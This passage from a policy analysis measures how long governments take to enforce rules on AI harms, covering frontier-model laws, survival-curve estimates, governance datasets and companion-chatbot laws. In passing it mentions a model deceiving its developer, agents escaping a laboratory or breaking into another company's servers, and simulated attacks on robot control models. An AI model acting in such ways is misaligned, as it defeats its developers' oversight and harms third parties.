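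On August 31, 2026, the European Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under an older EU law, the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). That law entered into force two weeks before ChatGPT's release, but its strictest duties apply only after a designation, which in this case took about 3.8 years.

### China's measures

China was faster than any Western government. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. The regulator and six other agencies issued the final measures in July, and the measures took effect on August 15, 126 days after the draft.

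The regulator had recently written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so it had the authority and a template to copy. It did not need a legislature's vote. The final measures were milder than the draft. For instance, they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

A company that offers the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures hold providers responsible for illegal content, including anything that threatens state power. Authorities can order corrections, suspend a service, or impose penalties under China's existing data and cybersecurity laws. In 2024, a district regulator in Chongqing penalized a company for offering the public a service based on ChatGPT without a security assessment.

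China's lag was nine months and the EU's was nearly four years, but China's 2023 measures only partly address the problem that the EU's rules cover. They mainly control what a public service produces, and most have little to do with an agent escaping from a laboratory or a model that helps to make weapons. China's lag was therefore very short for politically forbidden text, but its measures are at best a partial rule for catastrophic accidents.

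### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed a frontier model bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of where a company used its model.

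Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. Most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025 and SB 53 applied from January 2026, so the veto delayed the state's frontier-model rules by a year. The requirements also changed. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law does not specify which risks are too high to accept. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $10 billion up to $300 million.

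New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The law applies from January 1, 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

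Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it applies from the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that the value of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad result.

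Only California's law was in force by early December 2026, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under it. The lack of cases is weak evidence of poor enforcement, because the law was less than a year old and most of its duties are easy to meet on paper. The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

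### The federal path

The United States imposed a binding federal duty on frontier developers before the EU did, but it lasted less than a year. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require that developers report training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. In January 2024, the White House announced that the department had used the 1950 Act to compel such reports. A permanent reporting rule, proposed that September, never became final.

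Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted 448 days. A president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs no vote, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. Congress has passed no frontier law to replace this one. The US lag from ChatGPT was 1.2 years, but as with Minnesota's nudification ban, the record should also include the date the rule stopped applying.

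The next federal step, an executive order in June 2026, called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The government said it was concerned that US adversaries would use the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which describes the restrictions as temporary. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the voluntary framework and these interventions amount to a licensing system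 in practice.

### Old powers, used quickly

Export controls are much older than frontier models, and their main statute dates from 2018, so the Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress. If a government can use an existing law to take a model off the market in one day, it may seem wrong to say that the United States lacks enforceable rules for frontier models.

On March 30, 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It acted under the EU's 2018 privacy law, well before there was any law written for such models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

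Both orders bound a named company, so both belong in the record as general-law dates. Italy's is the stronger example because the privacy law had been public for years and applied to every company, and OpenAI's competitors could read the order and see what to change. Its duties also remained in force after the ban ended.

The American order ended a much narrower lag, concerning foreign access to two models from one developer. Export law contains no general standard for how safe a model must be. Competitors could learn from the order that the government might intervene, but not how to prevent an intervention. The Information reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Anthropic restored the models, but the episode gave the public no rule for future cases.

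The same order caused a regulatory delay for customers, who lost a working product for 19 days until the government permitted it again. Governments that act through informal requests and sudden orders can delay developers while the lag for the public continues, because nobody has written down the duties.

So the June order should count as a short lag only for the harm it addressed, with July 1 as its end date. It is good evidence that a government can act fast once it decides to, but it does not end the American lag on frontier safety.

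### Rules that come before the harm

Most of the laws in this history aim partly at disasters that have not happened. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. No documented incident appears to have met that definition.

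The lag from harm is then negative, but nobody can calculate it yet. Let $t_4$ be the enforcement date and $h$ the unknown date of the first catastrophe. If there has been none by today, $h$ is later than today, and

$$t_4 - h < t_4 - \text{today}$$

As of December 5, 2026, California's lag was below −338 days and the EU's was below −125 days. Both figures become more negative every day without a catastrophe. New York's and Illinois's laws will precede the harm only if no catastrophe occurs before January 2027.

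The argument for legislating this early is that waiting could do great harm. Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that dangerous capabilities may spread quickly once a model is released, so a rule adopted afterwards may come too late to contain them. They wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous and to require risk assessments before deployment. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

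The opposing argument is Collingridge's information problem, that legislators who act before a harm occurs have to guess what form it will take. The EU now appears to have guessed partly wrong in its Act, which applies the duties on systemic risk to models on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was still in the laboratory. Similarly, the Texas law on election deepfakes covered video, but the first serious case used audio. The EU's mistake was easier to foresee, though, because *Frontier AI Regulation* had argued in 2023 that governments needed to intervene during development as well as after release.

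California's law has a similar weakness. It covers models before release, but three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may fit none of them, so the law can miss smaller accidents that would warn of a disaster.

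Early rules have some value even when lawmakers predict capabilities imperfectly. Because the duties and powers already existed, the Commission could send formal questions within weeks of the breach instead of starting a legislative process. Transparency laws can also help a government write a better rule later. But a negative lag is a much smaller achievement for a duty to publish a safety plan than for a duty to keep a dangerous model off the market, and only the EU clearly has the second kind of power.

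### Years from each model to each rule

The table gives each rule's lag from GPT-3 (May 28, 2020), ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) and GPT-4 (March 14, 2023). The last column marks the rules that came before the catastrophic harms they target.

| Rule or action | End of the interval | From GPT-3 | From ChatGPT | From GPT-4 | Ahead of catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order against ChatGPT, existing privacy law | March 30, 2023 | 2.8 years | 120 days | 16 days | Different aim |
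| China's generative AI measures apply | August 15, 2023 | 3.2 years | 258 days | 154 days | Mostly a different aim |
| US reporting duty under the 2023 order (revoked January 20, 2025) | January 28, 2024 | 3.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | Yes, until revoked |
| EU AI Act adopted | June 13, 2024 | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | Yes |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2, 2025 | 5.2 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | Yes |
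| California's SB 53 applies | January 1, 2026 | 5.6 years | 3.1 years | 2.8 years | Yes |
| US export-control action against two Anthropic models (ended July 1) | June 12, 2026 | 6.0 years | 3.5 years | 3.2 years | Yes, for foreign misuse only |
| EU can enforce its duties | August 2, 2026 | 6.2 years | 3.7 years | 3.4 years | Yes |
| First EU penalty on a general-purpose model | None by December 5, 2026 | Over 6.5 years, unfinished | Over 4.0 years, unfinished | Over 3.7 years, unfinished | – |
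| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply | January 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 6.6 years | 4.1 years | 3.8 years | If none occurs first |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 (scheduled) | At least 7.6 years | At least 5.1 years | At least 4.8 years | If none occurs first |
| US federal statute on frontier models | None by December 5, 2026 | Over 6.5 years, unfinished | Over 4.0 years, unfinished | Over 3.7 years, unfinished | – |

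## Estimating a typical lag when many cases are unfinished

Many of the harms in the histories of deepfakes, hiring software and frontier models still have no enforceable rule. Most people leave these unfinished cases out when they estimate a typical lag, because the cases have no end date. This makes governments look faster than they are. A harm that gets a rule after one year is soon included in the average, but one that takes 20 years is left out until then, and one that never gets a rule is never included.

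Treating every unfinished case as if it ended today is also wrong, because a harm that has gone four years without an enforceable rule will have a lag of more than four years.

### The survival curve

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some of the patients are still alive. They know that those patients survived for at least a certain time, but not how long they will live. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what became the standard way to use this partial information. Applied to regulatory lag, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the share of harms still without an enforceable rule after each length of time:

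$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is a waiting time at which at least one case finished, $d_i$ is the number of cases that finished then, and $n_i$ is the number known to have waited at least that long. The typical lag is the median, the time at which $S(t)$ first falls to one half or lower.

In an invented example, five of eight harms got a rule, after 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 years. The other three still have none after 4, 5 and 9 years.

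| Years since the start | What happens | Cases still followed just before | Share without a rule just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule arrives | 8 | 87.5% |
| 2 | A rule arrives | 7 | 75% |
| 3 | A rule arrives | 6 | 62.5% |
| 4 | An unfinished case drops out | 5 | 62.5% |
| 5 | An unfinished case drops out | 4 | 62.5% |
| 6 | A rule arrives | 3 | 41.7% |
| 8 | A rule arrives | 2 | 20.8% |
| 9 | An unfinished case drops out | 1 | 20.8% |

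The five finished cases have a median lag of 3 years. The curve gives a median of 6 years, the point where it first falls below half. Treating the unfinished cases as if they ended today would give 4.5 years, which is still too short.

The harm that has gone four years without a rule counts in the first three rows as still lacking one, since that is all that is known about it. It then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. Only three cases remain by year 6, so the rule that arrives then cuts the share of cases still without a rule by a third.

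The method assumes that the cases that drop out have the same prospects as the cases of the same age that remain. This assumption fails if, for example, legislators have already given up on the harms that still have no rule, or have set a date for one. The curve also stops at 20.8 percent, so these data can give a median lag, which needs only half the cases to finish, but not an average, which requires knowing how long every case takes.

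### Twenty dated cases

The dated AI histories cover 20 pairs of a harm and a place. Each lag below runs from the spread date to the enforcement date, and the cutoff is December 5, 2026. A case is still unfinished if a court has halted the rule or a president has revoked it. Illinois's 2020 law on video interviews does not count because it states no penalty.

| Harm and spread date | Finished, in years | Unfinished, in years so far |
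|---|---|---|
| Sharing sexual deepfakes, June 2019 | Virginia 0.0, California 0.5, South Korea 1.0, England and Wales 4.6, US 5.9 | – |
| Supplying tools for them, June 2019 | China 3.5, EU 7.4 | Minnesota 7.4 |
| Automated hiring, June 2017 | New York City 6.0, California 8.3, Illinois 8.5 | Colorado 9.4, Connecticut 9.4, EU 9.4 |
| Frontier models, November 2022 | China 0.7, California 3.1, EU 3.7 | US 4.0, New York 4.0, Illinois 4.0 |

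The 13 finished cases have a median lag of 3.7 years. A survival curve, which also counts the unfinished cases, gives a median of 6.0 years. On that curve, 65 percent of cases still have no rule after 3.7 years. The three unfinished frontier cases then drop out of the calculation, leaving ten. The next three rules, which are England and Wales's, the US law on publishing deepfakes and New York City's, lower the share without a rule to 58.5, 52 and 45.5 percent. The last of these brings the share below half for the first time, at 6.0 years.

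That figure depends heavily on a few cases. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws are due to apply on January 1, 2027. If both do, the same calculation on that day will give a median of 4.6 years, a drop of almost a year and a half in under a month. The method gave those two cases the same chance of finishing as any other harm that had waited four years, even though legislators had already set the date. Counting from the capability dates instead of the spread dates raises the median to 9.0 years. Treating halted and revoked rules as finished makes little difference. If Minnesota's ban and the US reporting duty of 2024 are counted that way, the median is 5.9 years.

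Even if the 20 cases were an independent random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the median lag would run from about 3.5 to 8.5 years. The cases are not independent, because New York amended its frontier law to resemble California's, and one EU amendment set the dates for both the nudification ban and the hiring duties. They are not a random sample either, because all 20 have had an enforceable rule at some time or have one scheduled.

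If a researcher added ten places that still had no rule on hiring software after 9.4 years, the curve would level off at 53 percent and never reach half. The researcher could then say only that the median was more than 9.4 years. So the 6.0-year median is at best an estimate for prominent harms in places inclined to regulate them.

### Biases the curve does not remove

The ten missing places are an example of picking cases because someone regulated them. A researcher who starts from a list of AI laws and looks up when each technology appeared will find only finished cases, while security researchers who collect attacks that no law covers will find almost none. The survival curve is misleading in both situations because it is calculated only from the cases selected.

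Some harms also end before any rule covers them, and a list of laws will miss these cases. For example, companies will probably retire many older AI models before the EU's duties on them apply, and a harm tied to such a model would end with it. The analysis should put these cases in their own category instead of counting them as still awaiting a rule, and should estimate separately how many harms get a rule and how many disappear first.

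Recent cases have not had time to show a long lag. A harm that first appeared in December 2024 can have a finished lag of at most two years by December 2026. If a dataset contains only finished cases, its recent entries will therefore look fast even if no government has sped up. This makes the dataset especially unreliable for judging whether the lag is shrinking.

Political scientists meet this problem in the US Congress, where a bill dies if it has not passed by the end of the two-year term. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) measures how fast bills gather supporters. A bill introduced late in the term has only a short time to gather them, so late bills would look fast in any case. To correct for this, the study shuffled the bills' introduction dates 1,000 times, requiring each bill to finish gathering supporters before the term ended. It then counted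 a speed-up as real only to the extent that it exceeded the one in the shuffled data. The same test would work on regulatory lags, with shuffled starting dates. A simpler remedy is to record the recent unfinished cases too, since the survival curve can use them.

Hindsight affects the choice of starting date. Once a technology is famous, historians look for its origins and often find an earlier starting date, which lengthens the measured lag. Few people do this for a technology that never became controversial. Hindsight can also shorten the measured lag if a researcher who knows when a law passed chooses the milestone that seems to have prompted it, such as ChatGPT instead of GPT-3 for frontier models.

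Sources written after the fact easily get into datasets, even when the makers try to keep them out. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1,260 AI policies to test whether language models could predict each policy's outcome, so they wanted only evidence from before each decision. They checked the prior events attached to 50 policies and found that source quotations supported 289 of 320. But 229 of the events they kept had citations to analyses published after the date of the bill. The events may well be correct, but the people who selected them were relying on writers who already knew which ones had turned out to matter.

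### The Governance Lag Index

Few datasets on AI rules record how long anything took, and those that do measure different parts of the lag. The Governance Lag Index comes closest to measuring the whole lag, because it runs from the first documentation of a failure to the enforcement date. Failure-First could calculate a lag for only nine of the 90 events in the version covering 2013 to early 2026. Those nine lags have a median of 2,032 days, or about 5.6 years. They range from 65 days for the Waymo recall to 3,008 days for racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

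The other 81 events have no enforcement date, so the project's headline figure leaves out 90 percent of its data. Nobody can draw the curve without the ages of those events, which the published summary doesn't give. The typical lag is much longer than 5.6 years if most of them are a decade old, but if most are only a year or two old, they provide little evidence about what happens after five years.

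The choice of events is a bigger problem. Failure-First studies ways to attack AI systems, especially those that control robots, and 69 of the 90 events relate in some way to robots and other machines. Of these, 63 have no enforcement date, including attacks that trick a robot's control model and drone hijackings that researchers carried out in simulation. An attack that has happened only in simulation would not be expected to have an enforcement date, because no authority can fine anyone for it. Wedd also states that the research informs the project's commercial services. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else choose the events.

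Failure-First compares its median with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft and 24 to 48 months for a new reactor design. The aircraft figure is the time from a manufacturer's application to approval, during which the plane may not carry passengers. It therefore measures a regulatory delay, not how long people were exposed to a danger before a rule on it existed.

The index has grown quickly, and its versions are inconsistent. When it had ten events, Failure-First warned that this was too few for statistical conclusions. It said the next serious version would need at least 30 events with complete dates, but the 90-event version has nine. In the 133-entry version, Failure-First describes prompt injection as the only event with a fully computable lag, at 1,421 days, even though enforcement was still pending. The ten-event version gave the same figure as the approximate time to a non-binding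 guideline. The longest "completed" lag in the 133-entry version, 3,362 days, ends with a non-binding NIST document.

Haste may be part of the explanation. Failure-First says it built a database of 38 incidents, a system for scoring their severity and 18 detailed analyses in one day. The index is useful as a list of possible cases, and its four dates are a sensible start, but its median should not be quoted as the typical lag for AI.

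### Counting bills

Other researchers study the passage stage, from proposal to enactment. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML that calls for closing the gap between AI development and regulation, analyzed US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025. It found that only 4.23 percent reached any terminal outcome. It linked the stalling to committees setting bills aside, difficulty coordinating many sponsors, and gaps in expertise.

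That percentage is hard to reproduce. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin gave the same figure in an earlier conference poster and defined it as the bills that passed or were voted down, divided by all those proposed. But their diagram shows that three of 150 bills passed and one was voted down, which is 2.7 percent. It also shows 89 bills stalled in committee, 26 with no action, 13 waiting on a calendar and 14 expired, which leaves four of the 150 unaccounted for.

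Khan and colleagues put the success rate for all bills in Congress at 6.25 percent, so AI bills do somewhat worse than average. But most bills on any subject fail, so a low percentage is weak evidence that Congress neglects AI in particular.

Neither figure is a length of time, and a failed bill is not the same as an unfinished case. A bill that has not been enacted dies at the end of its Congress, so a bill from 2018 can no longer pass. The harm it addressed may still have no rule, in which case the lag continues. Several bills may also address the same harm, and only one has to become law to end the lag. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave victims of sexual deepfakes a federal rule regardless of how many similar bills had failed. A 96 percent failure rate for bills therefore does not mean that 96 percent of harms lack a rule.

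In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues examined 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026 and found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Referral to a specialist committee is the main obstacle to a vote by the full chamber, while bipartisan support matters most for enactment. These results help explain where bills stop, but they do not show how many days bills spent at either stage.

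### The 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues give three examples of slow passage: a section on flood forecasting took 664 days, a law on training government purchasing staff in AI took 445, and a section of a law against human trafficking took 435. All three were enacted, but the corpus of 684 also contains documents that never got past the proposal stage and so have no passage time.

A Congress lasts two years, so a federal bill can take at most about 730 days from introduction to enactment, and 664 days is already close to that limit. An idea that Congress considers for six years will appear in the records as two bills that failed and a third that passed in perhaps 300 days. To measure the full length of the passage stage, a researcher has to link each bill to its predecessors and count from the introduction of the first one.

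The study mentions timing only in passing, and people who quote the 664 days as a typical lag are misusing it.

### AGORA

The documents in that study come from the AGORA archive. It held just over 330 items when Arnold, Schiff and colleagues described it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024), and it has grown since. Its makers released version 1.30.0 in June 2026 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AGORA Dataset*, 2026). They aim to include every US federal law and regulation on AI proposed or enacted since 2020, usually within a few months, but coverage of US states and other countries is still patchy.

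AGORA has better procedures than the Governance Lag Index. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, one person reads each document and decides which of 77 labels apply. A second person reviews the work, and the two refer serious disagreements to the archive's leaders. A written codebook defines the labels.

AGORA is organized by document, but a lag has to be measured for a particular harm. Each entry has the date of the proposal, the latest status (proposed, enacted or defunct) and the date of that status. No field shows when the technology appeared, when it first hurt anyone, or when an authority could impose a penalty. "Enacted" covers both laws in effect and laws that will take effect later. If a legislature repeals a law, the law's status becomes "defunct", and the structured fields no longer hold the enactment date. AGORA also splits large laws into sections,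 so a single vote in Congress can produce many entries that look like separate decisions. AGORA is useful for finding the end of a lag, but the start has to come from another source.

### A dataset that would answer the question

A better dataset would begin with harms, chosen before anyone checks whether a law exists. They could come from existing incident collections, several of which Failure-First names, including the OECD's AI incident monitor, the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, US crash reports for automated vehicles, and official records of medical-device and workplace injuries. Researchers would first group the incidents by type of harm, so that 50 similar crashes count once, and then draw a random sample of harms from each year. They would follow every sampled harm in a fixed list of jurisdictions, including places that rarely regulate.

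Incident collections are biased because they depend largely on what people report. They include harms that make the news but can miss an applicant wrongly rejected by software, who may never find out. Taking part of the sample from court filings and consumer complaints would reduce this bias somewhat. The dataset also needs a separate list of capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, perhaps drawn from developers' announcements of new models. Without that list, it will miss every rule that came before the harm.

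Even with no unfinished cases, it would take about 100 harms in a jurisdiction to place the middle of the curve within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to place it within 5. Unfinished cases carry less information, so a sample that includes them must be larger. Each jurisdiction also needs its own curve, because pooling legislatures that differ widely would produce a median that described none of them. Le and colleagues found that, among 99 bills whose fate was known, whether a bill was US federal predicted passage with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5.

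The table compares the dates such a dataset needs with those in the two existing collections.

| Date to record | In AGORA | In the Governance Lag Index |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, spread and harm dates, each as an earliest and a latest date | No | One date of documentation |
| An authority takes up the problem | No | Date of the first non-binding guideline only |
| First proposal, including earlier failed bills | Date for each document only | No |
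| Enactment | Yes, unless the law is now defunct | Yes |
| Application | No | No |
| Enforcement | No | Yes |
| First action, and the violation behind it | No | No |
| First success under a general law | No | No |
| Rule halted, repealed or postponed | Only a "defunct" status | No |

Recording the start as a range would let researchers estimate the lag from both the earliest and latest dates and show how much the result depends on that choice. Every entry should also include the date it was last checked, and should keep the old dates when a legislature changes them. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of how well AI models answer questions about the EU AI Act, bases its answers on the law as of May 1, 2026. An amendment with new deadlines entered into force less than three months later. A fixed cutoff is reasonable for a test, but researchers measuring lag have to keep updating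 unfinished cases.

The people who date the start of each lag should not know what happened in law, which would remove much of the hindsight bias. A separate group, with a lawyer from each jurisdiction, should date the rules. Two people should do each task independently, because a second reader who sees the first reader's decisions, as in AGORA, may be inclined to accept them. Neither group should consist of people who campaign for or against AI regulation.

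People coding lags will probably disagree fairly often about whether a law covers a particular harm, though they can easily agree on the law's date. In Le and colleagues' project, two people judged whether each of 90 pairings of an organization and a policy involved a benefit, a harm, neither or an uncertain effect, and they agreed on 72.2 percent. Where both had chosen either benefit or harm, agreement rose to 95.1 percent, so most of the disagreement was about whether there was a clear effect at all. When coders of lags cannot settle a disagreement, the dataset should publish both answers.

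AI could do some of the searching. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records whether a person or an AI system extracted each entry, has two researchers check any entry flagged as low confidence, and includes a check for translated documents. Entries marked as high confidence can still be wrong, so people should also check a random sample of those.

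## Whether the lag is shrinking or growing

People make two seemingly opposite claims about the speed of AI law. The first is that regulatory lag is shrinking in calendar time, with enforceable rules taking fewer months to cover harms that appeared more recently. The second is that the lag is growing relative to AI progress, because models now improve more during the wait than they used to. *Position*, the paper on stalled US bills, is closer to the second view and calls binding laws "limited relative to the pace of technical capability releases".

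The first claim is that the lag from the start date to the enforcement date gets shorter as start dates get later. The second is that AI capability doubles more times during the lag. Both are true if the lag falls but the doubling time falls by a larger proportion. For example, if the lag drops from 48 months to 36 while the doubling time drops from 8 months to 4, the public waits a year less, but capability doubles nine times during the wait instead of six.

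### The dated cases by start year

The 20 dated cases fall into three groups by spread date: automated hiring (2017), sexual deepfakes (2019) and frontier models (2022). Survival curves measured to the enforcement date give a median lag of 8.5 years for automated hiring, 3.5 years for sexual deepfakes and 3.7 years for frontier models.

Comparing cases over the same length of time removes the bias that makes recent ones look fast. All 20 cases have now run for at least four years, so four years is the window used here. None of the six hiring cases had a lasting enforceable rule within that time, compared with four of the eight deepfake cases and three of the six frontier cases. Counting the US reporting duty that President Trump revoked would raise the frontier count to four. On these figures, the lag shortened between 2017 and 2019 and has changed little since.

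Even the first drop may not be due to governments getting faster. Each group contains only one kind of harm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the start year from the effect of the kind of harm. Virginia could deal with deepfakes by adding a few words to an old law, while New York City had to invent a system of bias audits.

Following one legislature across subjects doesn't solve this. The EU's lags fall from 10.4 years for hiring (scheduled) to 7.4 for nudification tools and 3.7 for frontier models because one law, the AI Act, ends all three within 16 months of each other, between August 2026 and December 2027. When lags end at about the same time, the harm that appeared last automatically has the shortest one. The EU has not yet shown how quickly it would handle a harm that appears now. California's lags of 8.3, 0.5 and 3.1 years show no clear trend.

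Evidence from older technologies doesn't show a long-term decline in the lag either. The 1940s US law on nuclear energy and the 1970s Cambridge ordinance on gene splicing both took less time to go from capability date to enactment than the EU's AI Act, counting from GPT-3.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are probably the best recent evidence that the lag is shrinking. They play the part of a friend or romantic partner, often over months of conversation.

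In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. Character.AI agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no court decided in those cases whether its chatbots had caused the deaths.

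New York's governor signed the first state law on companion chatbots on May 9, 2025, only 199 days after the Setzer lawsuit. The law took effect on November 5. It requires operators to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind all users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue.

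| Starting date | To New York's law (November 5, 2025) | To California's law (January 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to the public, September 2022 (spread) | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Belgian death reported, March 28, 2023 (harm) | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 28, 2024 (harm) | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |
| Setzer lawsuit, October 22, 2024 | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

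These lags are much shorter than those for automated hiring. But counted from the spread date, California was no faster than it was with frontier models. The lag grows to about eight years if counted from 2017, when the companion app Replika opened to the public. New York legislators also sped up the process by putting the rules into the state budget, a bill that had to pass, much as the EU attached its nudification ban to a bill already under negotiation.

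Both states have since gone further. A second New York law bars a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature in conversations with minors, such as some suggestions that the chatbot is a real person. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law also protects users whose age the company has not checked, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. It covers general chatbots as well as those sold as companions, except for a few narrow uses such as customer service. It may be the first New York rule that clearly applies when a teenager confides in a general assistant.

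That law passed unanimously, and on June 13 Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported its final passage. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, at least 137 days later. The law applies from January 1, so companies get 65 days to prepare, less than half the time between passage and signature. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that California's second law, signed in September, requires developers to assess their models' risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

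Neither state appears to have won a penalty under its 2025 law by early December 2026. Attorneys general have mostly used older powers. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Character.AI has gone bankrupt, and New York's attorney general and others have asked the bankruptcy court to require safeguards for children and privacy if the company is sold, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). They warn that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings. Their request doesn't enforce a companion law, and Character.AI, the company best known for the harm, may disappear before anyone uses one against it.

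### The comparison with data protection

Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Accountability in AI* that the EU had moved from general principles to proposed regulation about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. The OECD issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The OECD issued AI principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed AI regulation in April 2021. These dates suggest a much larger speed-up, but Percy and colleagues were more cautious because the OECD may have been late to data protection and early to AI.

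Their two intervals end at different stages, since 1995 is an adoption date and 2021 a proposal date. The Commission had proposed the directive in 1990. With matching endpoints, the comparison looks like this:

| From the OECD's principles to | Data protection | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | about 10 years | 1.9 years | about 5 |
| Adoption | 15.1 years | 5.1 years | 3.0 |
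| Enforceable duties (AI: general-purpose models) | 18.1 years | 7.2 years | 2.5 |
| Enforceable duties (AI: hiring, scheduled) | 18.1 years | 8.5 years | 2.1 |

AI's lead shrinks at each later stage, so most of the time was saved before the Commission had a proposal. The original estimate of twice as fast fits the hiring duties well, although Percy and colleagues made it before the EU adopted the AI Act and later postponed those duties.

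Published principles are a weak starting point for measuring regulatory lag, because they are soft law and their dates reveal little about when people first faced a harm. Sweden had a national data protection law in 1973, seven years before the OECD published its principles. The measured lag also depends on which principles are chosen. A review that Percy and colleagues cite found 84 sets of AI principles, the first from a British research council in 2011. Counting from 2011, the EU took about ten years to propose AI rules, the same as it took to propose data protection rules after the OECD's 1980 principles.

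Percy and colleagues thought the speed made ineffective rules more likely, because governments might settle on regulation before considering the alternatives.

### Why counting laws does not measure speed

The number of AI laws has risen. Stanford University's AI Index counted one AI-related law passed by US states in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024.

A legislature can pass more laws every year without responding any faster. Suppose it passes one law for each new harm, always five years after the harm appears. If 10 new harms appear in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, it will pass 10 laws in the sixth year, 20 in the seventh and 40 in the eighth, with the same five-year lag each time.

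Counting laws also gives very different laws equal weight. New York's two companion laws count as two, although the second partly fills gaps in the first. Colorado's 2024 law would count for that year even though it never took effect. A statute that funds AI training for officials would count as much as one that bans nudify tools.

### The capability clock

A capability clock measures lag in doublings of AI capability instead of months. To read it, divide the lag by the doubling time:

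$$C = \frac{L}{D}, \qquad \text{growth during the lag} = 2^{C}$$

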